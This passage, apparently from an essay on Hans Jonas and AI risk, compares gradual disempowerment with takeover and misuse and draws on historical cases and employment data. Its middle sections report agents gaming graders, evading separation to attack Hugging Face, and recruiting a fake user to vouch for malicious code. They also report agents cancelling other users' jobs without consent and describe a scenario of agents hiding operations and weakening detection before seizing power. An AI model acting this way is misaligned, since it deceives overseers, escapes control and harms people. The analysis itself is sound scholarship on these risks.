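Two other critics of technology developed similar ideas. The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992), who like Jonas had studied under Heidegger, described a "Promethean" gap between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel responsible for. Chiarello explains in *Do poderio tecnológico ao dever de responsabilidade* that while Jonas derived greater duties from greater power, Anders thought people's sense of responsibility weakens as the effects of their acts grow. The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), used the term "reverse adaptation" for people's adjustment of their goals to suit the technical means they have. He also described how large technical organisations gain influence over the markets and regulators that should control them, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues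 fear from AI companies. Chiarello objects that Anders and Jonas both concentrated on restraining technology and neglected the possibility of giving more people a say in how scientists and engineers develop it.

Philosophers who bring Jonas into discussions of AI have mostly used his duty to future generations and his rule about fear. Moreta Reyes mentions AI only briefly, as one of several dangerous technologies, but raises a relevant question about whose future we ought to protect. AI successors might be acceptable if the duty is to conscious beings of any kind, but Jonas's imperative requires that there be human beings.

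*Entre a destruição e a redenção* (Henriques, 2025) applies Jonas to AI at more length. Henriques defends a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. Henriques supports him with Jonas's rule that people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He argues that an unnecessary halt would only pause technical development and capitalist competition, whereas everyone would die if the critics of AI were right and nobody stopped.

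The second half of this comparison is hasty, because a long pause could also delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives. Henriques mentions unemployment as the main risk for now, but he applies Jonas's rule to an AI that does not do what people want, which is a technical failure. The rule applies equally well to both dangers, so a reader can accept Jonas's advice about fear and still think technical failure is the greater threat.

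## The view that failure and misuse remain the greater dangers

Many AI researchers think technical failure is the greater threat, and some expect it within a few years. In November 2026 Christiano, who in 2019 had described a slow decline, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. If he is right, AI systems could seize control long before people gradually lose their influence. That would count against Jonas's claim that failure and misuse are the lesser dangers, which is the part of the success thesis for which he offered the least support.

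### A takeover or an attack could come first

Christiano has in mind a takeover in which people could no more stop the AI systems than a single citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling this "something like a coin flip" over three years if AI development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he put the risk for the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation behind the AI company OpenAI, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. His figures are personal judgements, with no record of earlier takeovers to check them against.

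He still worries that developers reward AI for high scores, which a system can sometimes raise more easily by deceiving the grader than by helping anyone. Field relates an example Christiano gave from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, an AI agent posted malicious code on a public site for software projects. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code.

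A much larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software and had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The three investigators, from the evaluation group METR and the safety lab Redwood Research, had only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week.

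The incident is strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developers' wishes, but it is weaker evidence about takeover because the agents were trying to pass a test. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless thinks that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. There is no scale for measuring that distance. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the remaining steps.

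Misuse doesn't require such a failure, since a thief or a dictator can do great harm with AI that works perfectly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's warning that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down because its newest model looked dangerous, an adversary might steal the model and carry on.

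Jonas thought nuclear war was fairly easy to avoid because people give up nothing useful by avoiding it. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI takeover. The systems that might seize control are the same ones that write software and prove theorems, so people would have to give up benefits to be safe from them. A takeover would still be a failure, because the systems would not be doing what anybody wanted, but much of the pressure to build them would have come from commercial success.

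The slow danger remains even if a takeover would come first. If the chance of a takeover really is a coin flip, and gradual disempowerment has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of happening in a world that escapes one, then its overall chance is half of 20%, or 10%. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that other disasters could strike earlier and faster, but worlds that survived them would still face gradual disempowerment.

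### What aligned AI would do for its users

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, doubts that the slow danger would be existential even in those worlds. Discussing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues on the online forum LessWrong, he assumed that developers can align an AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. People could then have capable AI representatives that protect their property and power and warn them of threats to either. Greenblatt thinks the result might be very unequal, and he worries about people using AI to seize power, but he does not see how everybody would lose control.

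*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will still receive income from capital after their wages disappear. If AI systems earned wages, developers could make so many copies that competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Only a few dozen people might be in charge of the leading states and AI companies. They would deal with one another repeatedly, like the two insurers, and would have honest AI advisers, so they should be able to agree not to ruin themselves. The essay guesses that a future in which all people lose power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

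A participant in the LessWrong discussion cited an older calculation by Christiano to address the possibility that most people ignore their advisers. In the calculation, misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the long-term future. People control 99% but spend only a tenth of that, or 9.9%, on the same purpose. The AI then has 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the influence, which is far more than its share of resources, but people keep the rest. Christiano considered this a one-time loss, which is correct only if the resources people set aside for the long-term future then grow as fast as the AI's.

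*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that AI would remain only partly aligned throughout a slow decline. The decline would take years, during which people could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Alignment would keep improving if these systems were aligned well enough to help, but if they sabotaged the work, people would again face the problem of AI takeover. On this view, a lasting loss of power requires either seriously misaligned AI or a concentration of power in a few people's hands, which competition could bring about without anyone seizing power.

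The researcher Steven Byrnes, who found both sides persuasive, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" in reply. If people lack wisdom, an AI system that satisfies their preferences will not create it. For example, a minister might prefer not to hear that her policy will weaken parliament in twenty years. An obedient assistant would respect her wish, and she may later be very unhappy with the result, although the assistant was aligned with her throughout. Developers could instead build assistants that press people to think further ahead, but those assistants would be steering their users, and the developers' own values would influence what people end up wanting.

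*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also presents objections to its own view at some length. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and a company may not want to sell AI that is frank about the harm the company does. Agreements between countries might fail because neither side will let the other's AI inspect how its systems were trained. The essay calls this case "more convincing than I expected", but still maintains that AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check what it says, and that this truthfulness may well spread to other subjects.

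Greenblatt's argument therefore requires aligned AI that is also willing to say unwelcome things, and the people who need its advice must have access to it and act on it. These conditions are demanding, but the few dozen leaders the essay has in mind could meet them, since they have strong reason to want honest advice about their own survival.

This would be little comfort to most citizens, because if the critics are right, control stays in human hands but nearly everyone loses it to a small group. That group would not have to seize power in any obvious way. One author of *Gradual Disempowerment* said in the discussion that the more slowly things change, the less difference there is between grabbing power and growing to avoid being outcompeted, and asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab.

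### Loyal agents and poor collective results

In Greenblatt's picture, each person has an AI that serves them well. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a small version of this in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce: a computing budget, a queue for software releases, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In some runs, a single agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another.

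The groups did worse with separate agents in all four settings. For two of Anthropic's models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the results in three of them were as follows, as a share of the best possible result or, for the clinic, of urgent cases the agents handled properly:

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
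| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a request that affected the whole group, such as asking to pay more than an even share of the bill so that the others paid less. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Much of the shortfall had little to do with loyalty. When the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived. Agents like these are failing their users, so better agents might remove the problem.

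Another result comes closer to a real conflict between loyalty and the common good. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run. The group gained from agents overriding other people's wishes, since runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

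In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the agents shared a goal, so conflicting interests could not explain a bad result. One task was to build a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 true cases, the program had to treat at least 27 people, which would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up.

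In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. On a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's team did only 3 points worse than its single agent, while the other four models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than theirs. Someone who tested only the single agent could not have predicted either gap.

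Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, or to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

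The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies that worked, including stricter instructions, which raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent.

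### From simulated teams to societies

These experiments refute the general claim that agents which behave well alone will also behave well together. They can also help identify causes, because the researchers could add a safety lead, leave everything else the same and run the task again. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and deliberately made the two goals incompatible, so we can infer little about ordinary work from the size of the gaps they found.

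A society differs from these teams in ways that could make its results better or worse. The clinic runs lasted only a simulated morning, whereas real patients would have time to complain, and the clinic would change its booking system or lose them to another. On the other hand, none of the simulated agents worked for a firm that could go bankrupt if it spent an extra hour checking for harm. Neither experiment measured human influence, so a team could score 100% on every task and still leave people with no say in what the tasks were.

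The remedies are also harder to apply outside the laboratory. Researchers can appoint a lead because they control the whole experiment, but nobody has that authority over rival firms or countries. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a lead will not always be available in systems that arise on their own. Giving everyone the same agent worked well partly because that agent knew every user's needs and could decide for all of them, so whoever controlled such an agent for a whole country would have enormous power.

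The experiments therefore weaken the assumption that good individual agents are enough, but they do not show that the collective failures would last. The remedies were simple once somebody saw the problem and had the authority to act. Greenblatt could fairly reply that capable AI would help people find such remedies sooner.

### Dependence makes a failure harder to reverse

Either of the two dangers could make the other worse. One author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote in the LessWrong discussion that they find the idea interesting in large part because gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely.

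Cotra describes how this could happen. Agents first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and weaken the systems that might detect it. The company keeps giving them more of its work, including the development of new models, until they effectively control it. By then, governments and armies may depend completely on the company's AI, and the agents could seize power by force. The hidden operation is a technical failure, but the agents would have much less power to seize if people did not already depend on AI that seemed to work well.

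Suppose AI runs a country's electricity grid for fifteen years, more cheaply and with fewer power cuts than before. In the second year, engineers who discovered that the system was disobeying them could have switched it off and run the grid by hand. By the fifteenth, those engineers have retired, and switching it off would mean weeks without power, so the government may keep running a system it knows it cannot trust. A general who took control of the system could threaten the government with the same blackout.

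An invented example shows how much dependence on AI could matter. Over a decade, there is a 10% chance that AI or people make a serious attempt to seize power. If people can still run essential services without AI, one attempt in five succeeds permanently, so the total risk is 2%. If they can't, four in five succeed, and the risk is 8%. Starting from 8%, halving the chance of an attempt would reduce the risk to 4%, while restoring people's ability to manage without AI would reduce it to 2%. With other figures, preventing attempts could reduce the risk more than reducing dependence would.

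Protecting against fast dangers such as misuse can also contribute to the slower danger of gradual disempowerment. A government might allow only two or three heavily guarded companies to develop the strongest AI, so that criminals and hostile states could not steal it. Fewer people could then misuse the technology, but the rest of society would have less power to bargain with those who controlled it.

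### What would decide the priority

Published guesses about likelihood are of limited use because they group the dangers differently. In contrast to the tenfold difference in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant in the LessWrong discussion put gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at around 40%, and a direct takeover by scheming AI at 20%, or perhaps 10% after safeguards. But that participant counted concentration of power together with gradual disempowerment, whereas the essay counts it as a rival danger, so some of the disagreement is about how to classify it.

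Timing is a reason to prioritise work on takeover and misuse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that by the time a takeover or a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, whereas people will understand a slow decline better as it unfolds and can use powerful AI against it. This argument holds only if people keep the means to respond, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose along the way. It therefore depends on whether a decline becomes too hard to reverse before its harms are obvious.

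The behavior of AI agents as they become more capable would also help show which danger is greater. If they keep deceiving graders and evading controls, preventing a takeover deserves most of the effort, and arguments about perfectly aligned AI have little bearing on the next few years. If developers solve alignment, what leaders do with honest advice becomes important. One could test this by giving the directors of several competing firms AI advisers they had reason to trust, then observing whether they gave up a profitable practice after being warned that it would eventually make them lose control. If most of them did, the result would support Greenblatt. If they understood the warning but continued because their rivals did, Kulveit and colleagues would have the better case.

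On the evidence of 2026, Jonas's ranking is probably wrong for AI in the near term. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked against their developers' wishes, while the lasting loss of influence to aligned AI is still a prediction. That justifies putting most of the urgent work into preventing takeover and theft, but work on dependence shouldn't wait, because a country that can still run its electricity grid without AI is safer from both dangers.

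## Whether societies correct the harms of a success in time

A country will keep the ability to run its electricity grid without AI only if enough people insist on paying for it. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks writers on gradual AI risk underestimate how strongly people would insist on this. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he objects that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any organised opposition.

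### A decline that nobody fights

Jedlička accuses both accounts of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. On this view, lower wages may lead to further losses of influence, but workers may also strike and push wages back up.

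Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could redirect the spread of AI, meaning causal processes that recur in many societies. One is that people respond to what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. A sound bank can fail if its customers all withdraw their money because they think it will fail. Similarly, the public may blame AI for layoffs that a company's own bad decisions caused. Such beliefs become powerful once people organise around them. Jedlička imagines one bloc of people who live off AI, including the employees and suppliers of AI companies, and another of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. He thinks the second bloc might organise better than earlier victims of machinery, because many of its members would be highly skilled professionals.

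Early choices can also become very hard to undo. Before the Civil War, US railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models, may be as hard to reverse. Countries also differ in their laws and politics. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's Communist Party can control both the companies and the public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose influence together. Kulveit and colleagues expect that they would, and call disempowerment global and permanent.

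The last mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička describes a 2026 study in which children grew attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may later defend AI, while others may turn against it out of reactance, an urge to restore a freedom they feel they are losing.

Not all of these mechanisms slow AI down. Attachment and early commitments could just as well make people keep a harmful technology. Jedlička concedes that he has not worked out when any one mechanism becomes decisive. His argument makes a smooth decline look less likely, but he cannot say how likely the alternatives are.

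Jedlička's main proposal is to distinguish the technological "singularity", a supposed threshold at which AI progress transforms everything, from a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect that threshold. For example, voters who believe that AI is about to take their jobs might elect a government that closes data centres, years before AI could have done those jobs. Their belief would then have prevented the job losses, much as Jonas hoped his own warnings would prevent what he warned about.

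Jedlička's alternative is turbulence, which he does not claim is safe. A failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, while a successful one might turn against AI researchers. His precedents are not reassuring either. Printing helped spread the Reformation, and he thinks it plausibly contributed to the Thirty Years' War. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, did not stop the mills from mechanising.

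Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of this, because their argument is compatible with resistance that fails. They expect unions to lose leverage once employers can replace workers with AI, and they expect governments to use AI surveillance to predict unrest and suppress it early. Examples of protest therefore cannot settle the dispute. Earlier technologies that brought both large benefits and cumulative harm are more useful evidence, because they show when people managed to reduce the harm.

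### Population growth slowed without a plan

Population growth was half of what Jonas feared about industrial civilisation, but the growth rate has since fallen. It peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and was below 1% by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). A fall from 2% to 1% lengthens the time a population takes to double from about 35 years to about 70. Women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and now have 2.3, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute, of UN figures.

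*World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink slightly. Its forecast for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one the United Nations made a decade earlier, and it puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% then.

The growth rate of the world's population had already been falling for sixteen years when Jonas published his book in 1979, although the number of people added each year kept rising until around 1990. The slowdown did not require global coordination. More children survived, women spent longer in education and contraception became easier to get, so many couples wanted smaller families and could have them. Some governments, notably those of China and India, also used force, but birth rates fell in many countries that did not.

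The wealth and medicine that made the population grow later gave people reasons to have fewer children, which counts against Jonas's picture of success that feeds on itself. The case is also a poor example of correction, because most parents had fewer children for their own reasons and helped the biosphere only incidentally.

The slowdown in population growth came too late to keep the population from almost doubling since 1979. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have also nearly doubled. Average emissions per person are about the same, because cleaner and more efficient technology has roughly offset higher consumption. Jonas was too pessimistic about birth rates, but his argument also depended on the claim that efficiency would not keep up with total growth, and for carbon dioxide it has not.

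### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic or flammable refrigerants. They worked so well that manufacturers also put them into spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. A year later the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, recognised the danger and called for an intensive research programme (WMO, 2025). Governments agreed on a framework in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

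No one recognised the harm for more than forty years, and countries took another thirteen to agree on limits. Every country eventually joined the protocol, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. The WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

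The ozone layer's recovery has been uneven. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole among the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and a NASA scientist estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. A single year can therefore mislead, since the 2025 hole alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved, while the 2026 hole alone could suggest that the treaty had failed.

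Success depended partly on substitutes for the banned chemicals. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. This is a good example of Jonas's point that much technical effort goes into emergencies that earlier technology created. In 2016, countries used the same treaty system to agree to cut HFCs as well, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

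Another gap that remains open is the protocol's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed it because they thought that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. A study from April 2026, reported by Down To Earth, found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. Emissions are therefore roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed level and the original estimate had been right (2.63 × 3.6 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 19). At current rates, the exemption could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

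People found this gap because they kept measuring. Hundreds of scientists contribute to a full review every four years, and the next one, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

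### Greenhouse gases and antibiotics

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but fossil-fuel emissions were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to more than 420.

Almost everybody uses fossil fuels, and some companies and countries depend on the income from selling them. For most of the twentieth century there was no cheap replacement. Solar and wind power are now often the cheapest sources of new electricity, but steelworks and aircraft are harder to convert. Much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries.

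People recognized the danger even faster with antibiotics. Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that doses too small to kill bacteria would make them resistant to it. Resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide in 2023 were resistant to treatment.

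Antibiotics fit Jonas's thesis better than the other cases. Even correct use kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and careless use makes this worse. The patient gets the whole benefit but shares the harm with everyone else. New antibiotics would help for a time, but a company that develops one earns little from it, because doctors sensibly keep it in reserve. Societies have had partial successes, such as the European Union's 2006 ban on using antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster.

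| Case | When people recognised the harm | Who could act | Substitutes | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth | By the 1960s, about when the growth rate peaked | Each couple | Contraception | Growth slows, but the population stays large for generations |
| CFCs | More than 40 years after first use | A few producers and their governments | Good ones within years, though HFCs warm the climate | Mostly, by about 2066 |
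| Greenhouse gases | Scientists from 1896, governments by 1992 | Nearly every country, firm and household | Poor at first, now good for electricity | Only over centuries |
| Antibiotic resistance | Almost at once, in 1945 | Doctors, patients, farmers and drug companies everywhere | New drugs, which bacteria also learn to resist | Partly and slowly |

### When correction worked

In these cases, what people did about a known danger depended more on who would lose by acting than on the foresight to which Jonas attached great importance. Scientists saw the danger from antibiotics and greenhouse gases long before these caused much harm, whereas CFCs had been in use for decades before anybody suspected them. Early recognition therefore does not explain the difference in how societies responded.

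A couple who wanted a small family lost nothing by having one, and did not have to wait for anybody else to do the same. A small number of chemical companies made most of the supply of CFCs, and several of them could sell the replacement. No country gained military strength by keeping refrigerators that used CFCs. Far more people would have to give up fossil fuels or antibiotics, and many of them would lose out while others benefited.

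It also mattered whether people could remove the harm and keep the benefit. Refrigeration does not require a gas that releases chlorine into the upper atmosphere, so chemists could look for another one. Energy can also be produced without emitting carbon dioxide, though making it cheap took much longer. An antibiotic, however, favours resistant bacteria by killing the others, so chemists cannot fully separate the harm from the benefit.

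Finally, the ozone treaty needed institutions that could measure the damage, enforce limits and change the rules when the first version proved inadequate. Ozone loss caused skin cancer, but it did not weaken the parliaments and research stations that did this work.

Four cases, especially famous ones, cannot establish general laws. Down To Earth calls the Montreal Protocol a rarity. People may also have corrected some harms so early that they are now forgotten, which would make societies look worse at correction than they are. The opposite bias, which makes societies look better at correction than they are, is more dangerous. A civilisation with a 90% chance of surviving each of ten independent dangers has only about a 35% chance of surviving them all (0.9^10), but if it does, its historians will record ten dangers and ten survivals. Jedlička thinks societies have often escaped technological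 traps through self-correction, but he warns that past luck guarantees nothing with AI that is more intelligent than people.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Some conditions favour correcting the harm in time. Writers have warned about gradual disempowerment before it has happened. A handful of companies develop the strongest AI systems, using chips that very few firms can make, and data centres are too large to hide. In this respect AI resembles CFCs more than fossil fuels, although anyone with suitable hardware can run a model once its developer has published it.

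AI looks more like antibiotics than CFCs when it comes to substitutes. An employer who replaces staff with AI usually wants the work done without them, but doing the work without them also removes their influence. A tool that helped the staff instead could be a real substitute in some jobs, such as teaching or medicine, but a poor one for a firm whose main aim was to save wages. Governments also compete for military and economic advantage, so unlike the countries that gave up CFCs, a country that held back on AI might become weaker than its rivals.

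Human influence is also hard to measure, since there is no agreed unit for it. A treaty could limit the size of data centres or the tasks that governments hand to AI, but its members might disagree for years about whether the limits were working.

The most distinctive worry is that gradual disempowerment would weaken the institutions people would use to correct it. Fossil fuels are a milder precedent. Companies that had grown rich on oil and coal delayed action on climate change by funding lobbying and campaigns that cast doubt on climate science. But they still needed workers and customers, and governments still needed taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all these dependencies.

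How much this matters depends on speed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a society loses 5% of its remaining ability to correct such harms each year. After 13 years, the time from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol, it would have about 51% left. After 22 years, by which time rich countries had ended almost all CFC production, it would have about 32%. If early resistance halved the annual loss to 2.5%, the society would still have about 57% after 22 years. Protest could therefore be worthwhile even if it only slows the decline.

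*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a threshold beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild their expertise, because every attempt competes for money with the latest crisis and with AI systems that already do the work. In its simulation, institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not estimates for any real government. Institutions can also improve under pressure, as when damage to the ozone layer led governments to create a new treaty and better monitoring. Harm from AI could likewise lead people to found new unions or regulators, provided it became visible while they still had the means.

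### Resistance in 2025 and 2026

Public opinion has moved as Jedlička's argument would suggest. In June 2025, 50% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. But the number of people using AI grew very quickly over the same years. Like Jonas's captive beneficiaries, people can dislike where a technology is going and still find it too useful to give up.

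Jedlička mentions a few people who have gone much further, with hunger strikes in 2025 and attempts in 2026 to sabotage AI models by putting misleading data where developers would collect it for training. Opponents have also gone to court, and some companies have delayed their own models. Jedlička acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, but he thinks they could grow if they merged with other grievances, such as those about surveillance or censorship.

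Local opposition can have more immediate effects because a data centre needs land, water and electricity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a very large data centre after residents protested about its demand for water and power. The developer then redesigned the project to use less water and pursued it without the city. The residents won a change in the design, but a town that refuses a data centre may mostly affect where it is built.

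Strikes have produced the most relevant results so far. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023. US video game performers then went on strike from July 2024 until June 2025, largely over digital replicas of their voices and movements. Their new contract requires employers to obtain consent for such replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. Without this clause, a studio could keep generating performances during a strike and would have little reason to settle. The performers won it while the studios still needed them. Workers whom AI has already replaced could not pressure an employer to negotiate in the same way, and would depend on voters, courts or other workers to act for them.

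## Evidence on whether people are losing influence now

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, employers will need people like the video game performers less as AI improves, and people will hand over more decisions to AI and find them harder to take back.

The first two changes would follow from almost any labour-saving machine. Pocket calculators reduced the need for clerks, and most people handed over their long division without losing any say in how their country was run. If employers went on needing people as much as ever, that would count against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but a fall in that need would fit ordinary automation just as well. The best way to distinguish gradual disempowerment from ordinary automation is to find out whether people can still take decisions back, and researchers have collected very little evidence on that.

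### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most detailed figures on whether employers need fewer people come from the United States. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll records of millions of workers to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations had therefore fallen by 19% relative to the others, compared with 15% a year earlier.

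Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it more to support their own work.

It is unclear how much of this AI caused. When the first version of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work. They also list reasons for doubt: the gap shrinks once they account for education, part of it began before generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) was widely used,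 and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other researchers who found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

A wider measure gives a larger number but weaker evidence about the cause. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. That is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs the trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, firms mainly stopped hiring. The report's researchers point out that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic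 hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace, which nobody can check.

Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations where AI can do the most, and by 7.5% in those where it can do the least. These figures, reported in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), come from a study of more than 1,500 occupations by the Banque de France and the business school HEC. But Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues add in *Generative AI* that fewer contracts are ending too, and that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

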